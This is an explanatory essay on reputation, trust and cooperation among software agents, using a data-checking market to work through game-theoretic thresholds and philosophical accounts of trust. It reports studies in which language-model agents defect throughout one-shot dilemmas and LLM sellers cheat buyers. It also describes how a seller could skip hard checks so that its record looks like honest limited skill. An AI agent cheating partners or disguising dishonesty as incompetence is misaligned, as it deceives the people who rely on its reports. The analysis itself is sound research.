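# Reputation and cooperation among artificial agents in networks

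## The problem of cooperation among agents that can cheat

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions on somebody's behalf. Such programs now deal with one another as well as with people, and each may serve a different owner. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe a cooperation problem as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They call for more work on mixed motives, where agents' interests only partly overlap and problems of trust and deception arise. Reputation is one possible remedy, because an agent that cheats one partner may later meet another that knows about it.

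Suppose software agents buy data checks from one another. One agent has a list of, say, ten thousand supplier addresses and pays another to flag the wrong ones. An honest check costs the seller 1, mostly in computing time, and is worth 5 to the buyer, which would otherwise send orders to dead addresses. But the seller can also skip the check and report that the list is clean. The buyer can't tell at once whether the seller did the check, because the report looks the same either way and the buyer discovers a bad address only weeks later, if at all. The buyer could find out by repeating the check, but a buyer that repeats every check has no reason to pay for one.

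Companies are already building places for AI agents to trade. *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 through which agents complete transactions among themselves. *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a marketplace that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched later that month, where agents hire each other and settle the payments autonomously. A settled payment shows that the money arrived, but not that the seller did the work.

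Blockchain designers call a closely related problem the verifier's dilemma. Their systems rely on independent verifiers to check other participants' computations, and honest checking has a cost. *It Takes Two* (2024) explains that a bonus for catching cheats does not solve the problem because, as cheating becomes rare, a verifier hardly ever catches anyone, and no bounded bonus covers the cost of checking. The data seller is in a similar position. If nine lists in ten are clean, a seller that always answers "clean" without opening the file is right nine times in ten. The buyer could plant known errors and see whether the seller reports them. According to *It Takes Two*, planting works on lazy verifiers as long as the expected reward for finding the planted items covers the cost of checking. It is not enough against strategic or malicious verifiers, since somebody then has to verify the verifiers.

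### A single meeting

The sale has the payoffs of a donation game, in which one agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The donor cooperates by paying and defects by not paying. Here the seller is the donor, c = 1 and b = 5. The price of the check doesn't affect the seller's choice, because the buyer has paid in advance and the seller keeps the money either way. If the seller does the check, it ends up 1 worse off and the buyer 5 better off, a joint gain of 4. If it skips the check, neither payoff changes. A seller that will never meet this buyer again, and that nobody else is watching, skips the check because 0 is better than −1. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) also starts from the premise that the donor does better by defecting in a donation game that happens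 only once.

Research on reputation has relied on this game since Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that researchers use it because it rules out return favours between the two parties, leaving only the question of how an onlooker should revise the donor's reputation after seeing one action.

When two agents each sell the other a check at the same time, they play two donation games, which together make a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one agent's payoff.

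| | The other agent checks | The other agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| This agent checks | 4 | −1 |
| This agent skips | 5 | 0 |

Skipping gives an agent 1 more in either column, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. Both agents therefore skip and get 0, although each would have gotten 4 if neither had skipped.

A buyer can also refuse to buy. Suppose the price is 3. An honest sale then leaves the buyer and seller each 2 better off, but if the seller skips the check, the buyer loses 3 and the seller gains 3. A buyer that works this out does not buy, so both miss the gain from an honest sale. This is a form of the trust game, and it takes one more step of reasoning than the prisoner's dilemma. Buying is the better choice if the seller is honest, so the buyer has reason to refuse only once it sees that the seller does best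 by cheating.

Language models now behave in single meetings as this reasoning predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it used step-by-step reasoning. Fontana and colleagues had found earlier models more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a designer can hardly rely on cooperative tendencies left over from training. A prompt that asks for kindness helps only if the agent's owner chooses to write one. In the experiments, however, the models are told the payoffs, whereas an agent working on an address list has to notice for itself that it would gain by skipping.

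### Repeated meetings, records and neighbours

Contracts and trusted mediators can also change the incentive to cheat, and in tests by Tewolde and colleagues they produced more cooperation among capable models than repetition or reputation did. But a contract that pays for an honest check needs someone who can verify that the check took place, and such verification is scarce in the data market. The remedies below do not rely on an enforcer.

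Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it treated you. Its best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If two agents sell each other checks in every round and the probability of another round, δ, is 0.9, they play ten rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, an honest agent earns 4 a round and can expect 40 in all, while an agent that always skips its checks earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty earns more as long as the chance of another round is above one in five. The agents must not know which round is the last, because they would then have no reason to do the final check, so they would have no reason to do the one before it, and so on back to the first. Under tit-for-tat,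 one accidental failure can also set off a long exchange of retaliation. And direct reciprocity offers little to a buyer whose seller has thousands of customers and will deal with most of them only once.

Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it treated others. Suppose a seller skips a check for one buyer. When the seller later needs a check from another agent, that agent sees the record and skips the check too, even though it has never dealt with the seller. The seller saved 1 and now stands to lose 5 with every later partner that knows. This works only if the record reaches the next partner, which happens with some probability q, the observability. Observers also need a rule for judging whether an action earns a good or bad reputation. The simplest, image scoring, marks every agent that helps as good and every agent that refuses as bad, so even an agent that refuses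 to serve a known cheat gets a bad reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues describe eight rules, the "leading eight", under which a good agent may refuse a bad one and keep its good reputation.

Cooperation can survive without memory or records if agents deal only with fixed neighbours. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues placed agents on the nodes of a network, where each one helps all its neighbours or none of them. From time to time an agent drops out and its neighbours' strategies compete for the empty place, with better odds for those that earned more. Since strategies spread locally, cooperators end up next to other cooperators and receive more help than defectors do. Selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours, so the data market, at b/c = 5, could sustain cooperation with up to four neighbours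 per agent. This bound holds for large populations in which payoffs have only a small effect on survival, and it depends on how strategies spread. If agents instead reconsider one at a time and may imitate a successful neighbour, the limit falls to two neighbours per agent. If successful agents reproduce first and then displace a random neighbour, defectors always win. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (2019), note that experiments with people did not find the imitation that these models assume. Software operators may well copy a configuration that earns more, but they need not copy it from a neighbour. In an open marketplace, where any agent can hire any other, the clustering disappears.

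### Trust, cooperation and reputation

The data market helps to distinguish cooperation, trust and reputation, which much of the literature conflates. The seller cooperates when it carries out the check. The buyer trusts the seller when it relies on the report without checking everything, at the risk of loss if the report is worthless. The seller's reputation is what third parties know or say about its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it.

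Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, object to the common practice of measuring trust by counting cooperative moves, which confuses an outcome with one of its causes. They also object to defining trust as a state of mind, because nobody can reliably observe such a state in a language model or a person. They instead measure trust by how much an agent monitors its partner. An agent trusts when it has seen its partner cooperate often enough and then checks less. An agent that cooperates blindly from the first round does not count as trusting, which seems right, since its behavior does not depend on the partner's. Trust in this sense is useful because each check an agent can safely skip saves time and money.

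Honest sellers can fail to attract customers. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulated markets in which language-model agents trade expert services that the buyer cannot judge. In one version, buyers could see which treatment they received, and sellers instructed to favour efficiency set the same markup on the cheap and expensive treatments. Buyers could tell from the prices that these sellers had nothing to gain by choosing the wrong treatment, but no language-model buyer ever approached them.

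The reverse also happens. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, trade in a similar market. Each buyer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the seller knows which. A treatment that solves either problem costs the seller 6, and one that solves only the small problem costs 2. The market mostly broke down when buyers and sellers met only once. Over 16 rounds, a large majority of buyers entered the market, but sellers without explicit instructions to care about others kept cheating them.

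Those buyers may have entered the market without trusting the sellers. A solved problem is worth 10 to a buyer, and staying out of the market pays 1.6. At a price of 3, a buyer that expects the cheap treatment every time still earns 2 on average, because the treatment works in half the cases, so entering is reasonable even if the seller is dishonest. Erlei and Meub report that buyers looked at price levels and ignored what the markups revealed about the sellers' incentives. The buyers did rely on the sellers, then, but they need not have believed the sellers were honest. In the versions with "reputation", a buyer could recognise sellers from its own past dealings but learned nothing from other buyers. This is direct reciprocity, and its effects on honesty were small and mixed.

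A seller's reputation can also differ from its conduct. Perret and colleagues point out that a buyer may need to verify reviews before using them, and that language models make plausible fake reviews easier to write. Some of the effort of checking then shifts from the seller's work to its reviews. Even a truthful record of failures may mislead buyers if it does not distinguish cheating from lack of skill.

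### The kinds of artificial agent

Much of the theory concerns agents with fixed rules. Perret and colleagues, for instance, define five strategies, including tit-for-tat and one designed to exploit trusting partners, calculate what each earns against the others, and let the more profitable ones spread by copying. Such calculations can show exactly, under their assumptions, that a rule survives at one cost of checking and dies out at another, but they cannot establish that any actual software follows the rule.

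Learning programs start without a strategy and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive, so researchers can use them to test whether trial and error can lead to cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents in a donation game moved from always defecting to helping only partners with good reputations, once they gave the future enough weight and could see reputations often enough. However, the agents were designed to always refuse partners with bad reputations, so they only had to learn how to treat those with good ones. More broadly, Tewolde and colleagues argue that because researchers build rule-based and learning agents for a particular mechanism, it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under a different one.

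Language-model agents avoid that difficulty because the same model can read the description of a repeated game, a reputation system or a contract and act in each. They are also the most similar of these agents to the programs that companies are now connecting to payment systems. But their conduct depends heavily on their instructions. When Erlei and Meub told their sellers to care about efficiency, cheating almost disappeared, though the model and the market were the same. Such an experiment therefore tests a model together with a prompt, and a buyer in an open market usually can't see the seller's model or prompt.

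## Trust in ability and trust in honesty

Suppose a buyer in the data market has paid for an address check and forty of its orders still come back undelivered. The seller may have checked every address against a register that was two years out of date, or it may never have opened the file of addresses. The buyer should think less of the seller's ability in the first case and less of its honesty in the second, but it cannot tell from the undelivered orders which case occurred.

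Epistemic trust is confidence that an agent has the knowledge and ability to do or report what others need from it. Moral trust is confidence that the agent will be honest and keep its commitments even when it could gain by not doing so. The main accounts of trust differ over how much weight each deserves, and the simplest has no way to distinguish the two.

### What the truster counts on

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave that simplest account in 1988. He wrote that people trust someone when they think that person is likely enough to help them, or at least not harm them, that they would consider cooperating. On this view, the buyer needs only one number, the chance of getting a properly checked list, and doesn't have to ask what could go wrong.

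The economist Oliver Williamson objected that if commercial trust is an estimate of risk, economists can talk about risk and don't need the word "trust". Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that the word would be redundant if it meant only a probability, but they think the probability itself needs explaining. Their example is an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, and he has no interest in the colour of the young man's car. Someone who knows only the probability can't explain why character matters and the car's colour doesn't, or why a promise, a contract or some training should change the probability.

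In their own model, an agent that relies on another holds several beliefs about it: that it can do the job, that it intends to, that it won't change its mind halfway, and that circumstances will let it succeed. Castelfranchi and Falcone give each belief a strength between 0 and 1, assume that the strengths are independent, and multiply them:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

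Suppose the buyer puts opportunity at 0.9, because the postal register is sometimes offline. It puts ability at 0.8, intention at 0.9 and persistence at 0.9, since the seller may drop the job for a better-paid one. The product is about 0.58, well below any of the four figures. Opportunity depends on conditions outside the seller, so a buyer worried about it can pay for a backup copy of the register, which would not help with a lazy seller. In the model, each strength expresses both how probable the fact is and how far the agent trusts its own belief, so a value of 0.5 can describe either a seller that succeeds half the time or one about which the buyer knows almost nothing.

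Management research usually divides the grounds for trust into ability, benevolence and integrity, following a 1995 article by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor it. Benevolence means wishing the truster well apart from any profit, and integrity means keeping to principles that the truster accepts. A seller that gives every customer the same honest service has integrity even if it has no special concern for any of them. A public record is probably better evidence of integrity than of benevolence, because a seller's treatment of strangers shows which rules it keeps but reveals little about its concern for the next buyer.

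Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper started much of the philosophical debate, put goodwill at the centre of trust. As Kearns (2022) explains in *Contextual Trust*, she distinguished trust from mere reliance by what people may feel when it fails. Someone who merely relied on another is disappointed, whereas someone who trusted can feel betrayed. In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Alfano uses the case of lending a car to show why a careful buyer can't replace goodwill with better terms. The owner counts on the borrower to drive well and not to gamble the car away, but can't list every contingency in advance. If the owner has ruled out icy roads and the borrower takes one to escape from kidnappers, the owner will forgive it. Alfano therefore argues that the borrower needs good sense as well as competence and goodwill. An owner's instructions to a software agent have similar gaps, which the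 agent has to fill.

Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest instead of goodwill. In his account, a buyer trusts a seller when it thinks the seller has its own reasons to consider the buyer's interests, usually because the seller wants to keep doing business with the buyer. A good reputation that attracts customers is such a reason, so this account fits reputation systems more closely than Baier's does. It also implies that a buyer should stop trusting a seller that is about to leave the market.

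Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, argues that accounts of trust based on self-interest leave out people who keep their word out of duty. In her view, people trust partly because they believe that a relationship obliges the other to act as expected, which is why a failure can feel like betrayal. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to the game theorists' view that trust exists only where the trusted party would gain by defecting. On that view, two agents with a common goal can't trust each other. Yet each still depends on the other to do its share well, so epistemic trust matters even when neither has a reason to cheat.

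### Trust between programs

All of these accounts start from people, or from agents with beliefs and intentions. Taddeo (2010), in *Modelling Trust in Artificial Agents*, set out to define "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, for programs that have neither mental states nor feelings. In her model, a program calculates what share of another program's actions towards a similar goal have succeeded, and trusts that program only if the share is above a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that delegating the job is better than doing it alone, and Taddeo sets it above the average performance in the system.

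A seller with 90 good checks out of 100 scores 0.9 for checking addresses, but a buyer can't infer from this that the seller will keep data private. The score is a reputation based on the seller's dealings with everybody, so a buyer can use it even if the two will meet only once.

A newcomer has no ratio, so under these rules nobody trusts it. Taddeo accepts this because two programs without records can still deal with each other, as Crusoe and Friday did at first, and trust may come later. The high threshold is harder to defend. If the average in a market is 0.95, a seller at 0.94 fails the test, even though hiring it may be much better than doing the work oneself.

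Taddeo also calls trust a property of relations like buying or talking, one that changes how they happen, rather than a relation itself. In her example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Bob trusts her, so he starts looking for another shop. If he had heard the same words without trusting her, he would have walked over to check.

This suggests a way to measure e-trust by the effort it saves. If x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on supervising or replacing the other, Taddeo puts the level of e-trust at

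y = (1 − 2x)³

The value of y is 1 when the agent uses no resources on supervision, 0 when it uses half of them, and −1, which counts as distrust, when it uses all of them. A buyer that uses a quarter of its resources on supervision has an e-trust of 0.125. Taddeo stipulates the cube but allows other odd powers to reflect how friendly the surroundings are. With the fifth power, the same buyer's e-trust would be about 0.03, so the values are useful for ranking relationships calculated with the same power but mean little by themselves. The formula also gives a high value to a buyer that skips supervision out of carelessness. Taddeo excludes such a buyer by requiring that it choose its partner based on the partner's trustworthiness.

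An observer can work all of this out without looking inside either program, which is an advantage over accounts of trust that depend on beliefs or feelings. But the ratio mixes ability with honesty. A seller that fails ten times in a hundred because of a poor register gets the same 0.9 as one that skips ten checks.

### Why a report needs honesty as well as knowledge

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on a report, such as the one the data seller delivers, takes trust in the speaker's honesty as well as epistemic trust. Nobody has the time or skill to master every subject, so people depend on experts, whose knowledge doesn't help them if the experts misreport it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hardwig thought well-placed trust requires experts to recognise the limits of their own expertise as well as being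 honest.

Alfano reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people find things out. Inquiry is work that people can do carefully or lazily, so anyone who believes a report also trusts somebody to have done the work. Trusting someone to do a task, in turn, involves trusting their knowledge. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the plants trusts the neighbour to know, or find out, how much water is too much.

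Science is the hardest test of this claim, because scientists check one another's results. Senior researchers depend on students and junior colleagues for much of their data, and most of what any scientist knows comes from what others have written or said. Several philosophers have answered that self-interest is enough, because scientists compete for credit and a well-organised community filters out the distortions their ambitions cause. Frost-Arnold doesn't reject this answer, but she thinks it misses how much scientists gain by sharing. Her case study is the early twentieth-century community of fruit fly (*Drosophila*) researchers. She argues that scientists share materials and informal technical advice because they trust one another, and that science does best when it balances this trust with distrust and competition.

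Marchal and colleagues extend the argument to AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. They say such a system should show competence in its field, present its conclusions so that others can prove them wrong, and behave as a conscientious human inquirer would. The last requirement includes being truthful and honest about the limits of its knowledge. At those limits, a lack of ability is hard to tell from dishonesty. A seller that reports "clean" for a country whose register it can't read may be hiding the gap or may not know about it.

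An audit trail would help the buyer. Marchal and colleagues want an agent to be able to state, on request, which tools it used, how it selected its evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. A log of register queries would show if the seller never opened a file. An explanation that the seller writes afterwards is weaker evidence because, as Marchal and colleagues also point out, current models can give plausible reasons that do not reflect how they reached an answer. If the seller bought part of its report from another agent, the buyer needs the log of that sale too.

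Philosophers of testimony often use "epistemic trust" to cover trust in both ability and honesty. The narrower use, which treats trust in honesty as moral trust, is better suited to reputation because it lets a buyer ask whether a bad report should reduce trust in an agent's ability or in its honesty.

### Whether a program can betray anyone

If moral trust depends on goodwill, it may make no more sense to place it in a program than in a kitchen scale. Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems*, describes two positions in this dispute, one of which is that people can only rely on artificial agents, because they want predictability from such agents and because real trust requires a human relation. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised a related doubt about trust online. In Taddeo's summary, her argument is that physical contact and the usual moral and social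 pressures are missing there.

Baier's test makes the sceptical case clearest. A buyer may be annoyed with a program that skips its check, but the buyer can feel betrayed only by somebody who owed it something, presumably the owner who wrote the program's instructions. The buyer's moral trust is then in the owner, and the program is a tool that works well or badly.

The other side replies that nobody can fully predict what autonomous programs will do when they interact. Durante describes trust as a way of acting, at some risk, on relevant but incomplete information. Marchal and colleagues add the functionalist argument that if a system reliably behaves honestly and admits what it doesn't know, it does for others what an honest person does, whatever its internal states.

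Experiments with language models give this reply some support. New instructions nearly ended the cheating among the sellers in Erlei and Meub's experiment, so something other than the sellers' ability had changed. A buyer can try to estimate this other factor, and "willingness" is a reasonable name for it even if the program has no desires.

A sceptic could still reasonably object that a record covers only the cases that have come up, while goodwill is supposed to extend to those nobody foresaw. A seller may honestly check a thousand cheap lists and then fail to check the first expensive one. People change too, but an owner can change a program's behaviour between two sales by editing one sentence of its prompt.

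The functionalist view seems sufficient for a buyer deciding whether to send off a list. The buyer needs to know how the seller behaves when it could gain by cheating, and can judge this without settling whether the seller has a mind. However, the buyer should give less weight to a record that comes from smaller temptations or an older prompt. The sceptics are right that a buyer who wants compensation when something has gone wrong must turn to the seller's owner.

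### Deciding whether to rely

The buyer's decision itself is a short calculation. Let G be what the buyer gains if the seller delivers, L what it loses if the seller fails, and p the chance that the seller delivers. Relying on the seller then brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, and staying away brings 0. Relying pays when

p > L / (G + L)

If a properly checked list is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 6, then G is 4 and L is 6, and p must exceed 0.6. *And so, to Calculations*, a book chapter on modelling trust, similarly presents the decision as a comparison between the trust an agent has in a situation and the trust it needs there.

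To deliver, the seller must be both able and willing to do the check. If ability and willingness are independent, p is the product of their probabilities. A seller with 0.8 for each has a p of 0.64, which is above the 0.6 threshold, and the buyer gains 0.40 per list on average. If willingness is only 0.7, p falls to 0.56 and the buyer loses 0.40 per list on average, even though ability and willingness are each above 0.6. At an ability of 0.8, willingness has to exceed 0.75 for the seller to be worth hiring. If ability is below 0.6, the seller isn't worth hiring even if it is always willing.

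Castelfranchi and Falcone also assume independence, which can easily fail in a market. Sellers that find the work hard have more reason to skip it. Suppose again that 80% of sellers are able and 70% are willing, but that willingness is 80% among the able ones and 30% among the rest. The chance that a seller is both is then 0.64 instead of 0.56, and hiring becomes worthwhile. Skill can also make cheating easier to hide. If 80% are able and 80% are willing, but all the unable sellers are willing and only three quarters of the able ones are, p drops from 0.64 under independence to exactly 0.6, and the advantage of hiring is gone. The product also leaves out luck, since a seller that reports "clean" without looking is sometimes right.

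The required p is higher if the buyer has a better alternative than going without. If the buyer could check the list itself for a net gain of 1, the expected gain from using the seller would have to exceed 1. The required p would then be (6 + 1)/10, or 0.7, and the seller at 0.64 would no longer meet it.

More information about the seller can improve the decision, but Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a truster has enough evidence once the next piece would cost more than it adds to the decision. If a buyer knew in advance whether a particular check by the seller at 0.64 would succeed, it could avoid a loss of 6 in 36% of cases, which is worth 2.16 per list. Spending more than that on investigating the seller is wasteful, even if the investigation is perfect.

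They also think agents shouldn't decide every case by averages. An agent may refuse to risk a loss above a certain size, however improbable the loss and however large the possible gain. This makes sense for a buyer that would go out of business after a single failure, because it could not make up the loss on later deals.

### What a record of failures leaves open

Suppose a seller's record shows only that it delivered 56 good lists out of 100. Each of the three sellers in the table would produce about the same record, allowing for chance. The last two columns show how often each would deliver a good list if it were always willing, and if it were always able.

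| | Able | Willing | Delivers | If always willing | If always able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Seller B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Seller C | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

A longer record would not let the buyer separate ability from willingness. After ten thousand lists, the buyer would know the product of the two very precisely but would still not know either one.

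Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that an agent may reasonably decide differently about two cases with the same overall probability. This seems wrong for a buyer that cares only about its average payoff and can change nothing, since the three sellers are equally poor choices and Gambetta's single number is all the buyer needs. The reason a seller fails matters once the buyer or the market's operator can reduce the failures. Perfect incentives would make seller C completely reliable but do nothing for seller A, and perfect training would do the reverse. Either would lift seller B above the bar of 0.6.

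Seller A needs a better register, some training, or lists from countries it knows. Matching sellers to suitable work is often the cheapest of these remedies, but it requires records that distinguish one kind of job from another, as Taddeo's ratios do. Seller C needs a reason to do the work, such as repeat business, a record that later customers can see, or a deposit that it forfeits if a buyer catches it cheating. These incentives work only if the agent's choices respond to them, and some critics deny that language-model agents' choices do. If the remedies are swapped, penalties may drive seller A out of the market although it was doing its best, and a better register is wasted on seller C, which doesn't open the file. Honest failures like A's also move the cooperation threshold, because a cooperating agent can lose its good name through them.

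A buyer can sometimes separate a seller's ability from its honesty by announcing that it will verify a particular list. The seller then has nothing to gain by skipping the work, so its success rate on such lists approximates its ability. If a seller succeeds on 80% of announced tests and 56% of ordinary lists, it is willing to do the work on about 70% of ordinary lists, since 0.56 divided by 0.8 is 0.7. This estimate assumes that the seller uses the same methods in both cases. If it uses a stronger model or more computing time on the tests, the buyer will overrate its everyday ability and attribute to dishonesty some failures caused by weaker methods.

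The pattern of errors can also help distinguish inability from dishonesty. A seller that lacks skill should fail mostly on difficult addresses, such as those in an unfamiliar script, while a seller that never opens the file will miss the easy errors too. But a seller that knows buyers are lenient towards inability can check only the easy addresses and skip the difficult ones, which are also the most expensive to check, so that its record looks like that of an honest seller with limited skill.

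## When a good reputation is worth its cost

A public record gives a seller a reason to work honestly only if a good reputation earns the seller more than honest work costs. A simple model can show when it does. The model leaves out much of what happens in a real market, but the reader can check every step by hand.

In each round, every agent gives help once and receives help once, from different partners, so the data seller also gets a check from somebody else. As before, helping costs the giver c and gives the receiver a benefit b, another round follows with probability δ, and the next partner knows the agent's record with probability q. Every partner an agent meets is in good standing and helps anyone it doesn't know to be in bad standing. One recorded defection puts an agent in bad standing permanently.

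### The threshold

An agent in good standing that always cooperates receives b and pays c in every round. It can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds, counting the current one, so its expected total is (b − c)/(1 − δ). An agent in bad standing has no reason to go on paying c, because nothing can repair its record. It still receives b from partners that haven't heard about it, so it expects (1 − q)b/(1 − δ). The difference between the two totals is the reputational value:

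V = (qb − c)/(1 − δ)

Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, as in the data market, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. An agent in good standing then has an expected payoff of 40, and one in bad standing has 25, so good standing is worth 15.

By skipping a check, the agent saves c now and loses V from the next round on, if there is a next round. Cooperating therefore pays when c ≤ δV. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c − δc ≤ δqb − δc, and after cancelling −δc the cooperation threshold is

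δqb ≥ c

In the example, the left side is 2.25 and the right side is 1, so honesty pays comfortably.

Two well-known results are special cases. If the next partner always knows the record, q is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ c/b, which is the condition for direct reciprocity. The chance of another round must then be at least one in five, as it was for tit-for-tat. If another round is practically certain, the condition becomes q ≥ c/b, which Nowak and Sigmund found for indirect reciprocity in 1998. At least one partner in five must then know the seller's record. Because the model multiplies q by δ, a higher chance of another round can make up for fewer partners knowing the record. With q at 0.25, for example, δ must be at least 0.8. If q is below 0.2, the condition fails even when another round is certain.

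Glynatsi and colleagues calculate reputational value for a population in which everyone knows everyone's standing. Under their simpler judging rules, a bad mark lasts only until the agent next acts as a donor, and good standing is worth exactly b. If marks in the model above also lasted one round, good standing would be worth qb, or 2.5 instead of 15. But the threshold would stay the same. An agent that skips a check saves c in that round and loses an average of qb in the next, and a permanent mark only repeats that saving and loss for as long as the agent trades.

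### Who pays for upkeep

Records cost something to keep. A seller may have to log its queries, let somebody check a sample of its work and report the results, and together these cost it m per round. If only agents that keep cooperating pay this upkeep, c + m replaces c throughout:

δqb ≥ c + m

In the example, an honest agent can afford upkeep of up to 1.25 per round, which is more than the address check itself costs.

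A flat fee that every agent pays, whatever its standing, lowers both expected totals by the same amount, so the threshold is δqb ≥ c again, as long as the fee doesn't drive agents out of the market. A marketplace that wants honest sellers should therefore pay for its records out of a general fee if it can, because charging only the sellers that ask for certification makes honesty less profitable.

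Upkeep is worth paying for if it raises q enough. In the example, raising observability by 0.1 adds 0.45 to the left side of the condition, so better logging that achieves this strengthens the incentive to be honest if it costs an honest seller less than 0.45 per round. The model doesn't determine how many encounters somebody has to check to reach a given q, but researchers have studied this with simulations.

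Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, model a related cost that the parties pay once, before trading starts. One seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and the parties can pay to link the buyers so that each learns how the seller treated the other. At the data market's price of 3, an honest sale earns each side 2 and a dishonest one earns the seller 3. Without the link, a cheated buyer leaves and the other stays, so the seller has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of another round is at least one in three. With the link, a seller who cheats loses both buyers, so a chance of one in five is enough.

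If the chance is one in four, honest trade happens only with the link. The link is then worth 5.33 to the seller and 2.67 to each buyer. Raub and colleagues consider versions where the buyers split the cost and versions where the seller pays it alone. With these numbers, either side would pay up to 5.33, so a seller can have good reason to pay for its own surveillance. Their model assumes that any information that reaches a buyer is correct.

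### Accidental failures

Now suppose that an agent that tries to cooperate fails with probability e after paying its costs, and that the record counts the failure as a defection. Partners fail too, so the advantage of good standing shrinks to q(1 − e)b per round. An honest attempt also preserves the agent's standing only with probability 1 − e. Reputational value becomes

V = (q(1 − e)b − c − m) / (1 − δ(1 − e))

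The denominator is larger than before because good standing now ends with the agent's first accident, if trading has not ended already. The agent weighs the c + m it could save against δ(1 − e)V, and the same rearrangement as before gives

δq(1 − e)²b ≥ c + m

If the record separates accidental failures from deliberate ones, and only deliberate ones count against an agent, an honest attempt always preserves the agent's standing. This removes one factor of (1 − e), leaving δq(1 − e)b ≥ c + m. The other factor remains because partners' accidental failures still leave work undone, even when they are excused.

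The table uses the same numbers as before, with one attempt in five failing in the last two rows.

| | Condition | Value of good standing without upkeep | Affordable upkeep per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents | δqb ≥ c + m | 15 | 1.25 |
| Accidents count as defections | δq(1 − e)²b ≥ c + m | 3.6 | 0.44 |
| The record excuses accidents | δq(1 − e)b ≥ c + m | 10 | 0.80 |

Glynatsi and colleagues get only one factor of (1 − e), even though observers in their model don't excuse accidents, because a donor that fails to help, perhaps for lack of resources, doesn't incur the cost either. That assumption suits a seller whose computing budget has run out. A seller that checks every address against an outdated register has already done the work, so the squared factor suits it better. The model also includes observers that assign the wrong reputation with probability μ and defections that pass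 as cooperation with probability ε. For two of the leading eight rules, b/c must then exceed 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)). If all three error rates are 10%, b/c has to be above about 1.54, and the data market's ratio of 5 is well above that.

The threshold concerns moral trust, since it shows whether an agent could gain by not keeping its side of the deal. But the same condition includes 1 − e, which measures ability, a matter of epistemic trust. Without upkeep, honesty in the example stops being profitable once more than a third of attempts fail, or more than five ninths if the record excuses accidents. A market of incompetent sellers therefore tends to become dishonest as well, because a good reputation there earns little and is easily lost. A buyer that learns sellers' registers are getting worse should also lower its trust in their honesty. Better registers can make sellers more honest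 even if the penalties stay the same.

Excusing accidents invites abuse, since a seller that never opened the file can blame the register. Suppose the record excuses every real accident but also some deliberate skips. With the numbers in the table, this still allows more upkeep than punishing accidents, as long as fewer than about 71% of deliberate skips pass as accidents. The limit is this high because a habitual cheat has to get away with it every round, and being caught once ruins its reputation permanently. If bad marks lasted only one round, the limit would be 20%. Permanent marks are therefore useful when a record excuses accidents but sometimes mistakes deliberate skips for them.

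### Which assumptions carry the result

Permanent marks do harm when the record punishes accidents, because the assumption that all partners are in good standing no longer holds. In the example, an agent trades for ten rounds on average and one attempt in five fails. If newcomers replace the agents that leave, only about 36% of agents are in good standing at any time. If agents in bad standing help nobody, the left side of the condition falls from 1.44 to about 0.51, and honesty isn't worthwhile even with free upkeep. Excusing accidents prevents this, because honest agents never get a mark. Marks that expire after one round also prevent it, as long as agents aren't marked for refusing to help a marked agent.

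A reputation system can also allow a few failures before an agent loses its good standing. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies records that count an agent's defections over its lifetime. Two agents cooperate only if both have counts below a limit. In one example, each agent has an 80% chance of surviving to the next round, and 2% of cooperative moves are recorded as defections. If one recorded defection is enough for bad standing, only about 25% of agents are in good standing in the long run, because refusing to cooperate with a partner in bad standing also counts as a defection. If bad standing takes two recorded defections, the share settles at about 99% when all agents start with a clean record and about 65% when they all start with a bad one. But if the limit is too high, an agent far below it can defect for a while without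 losing its good standing.

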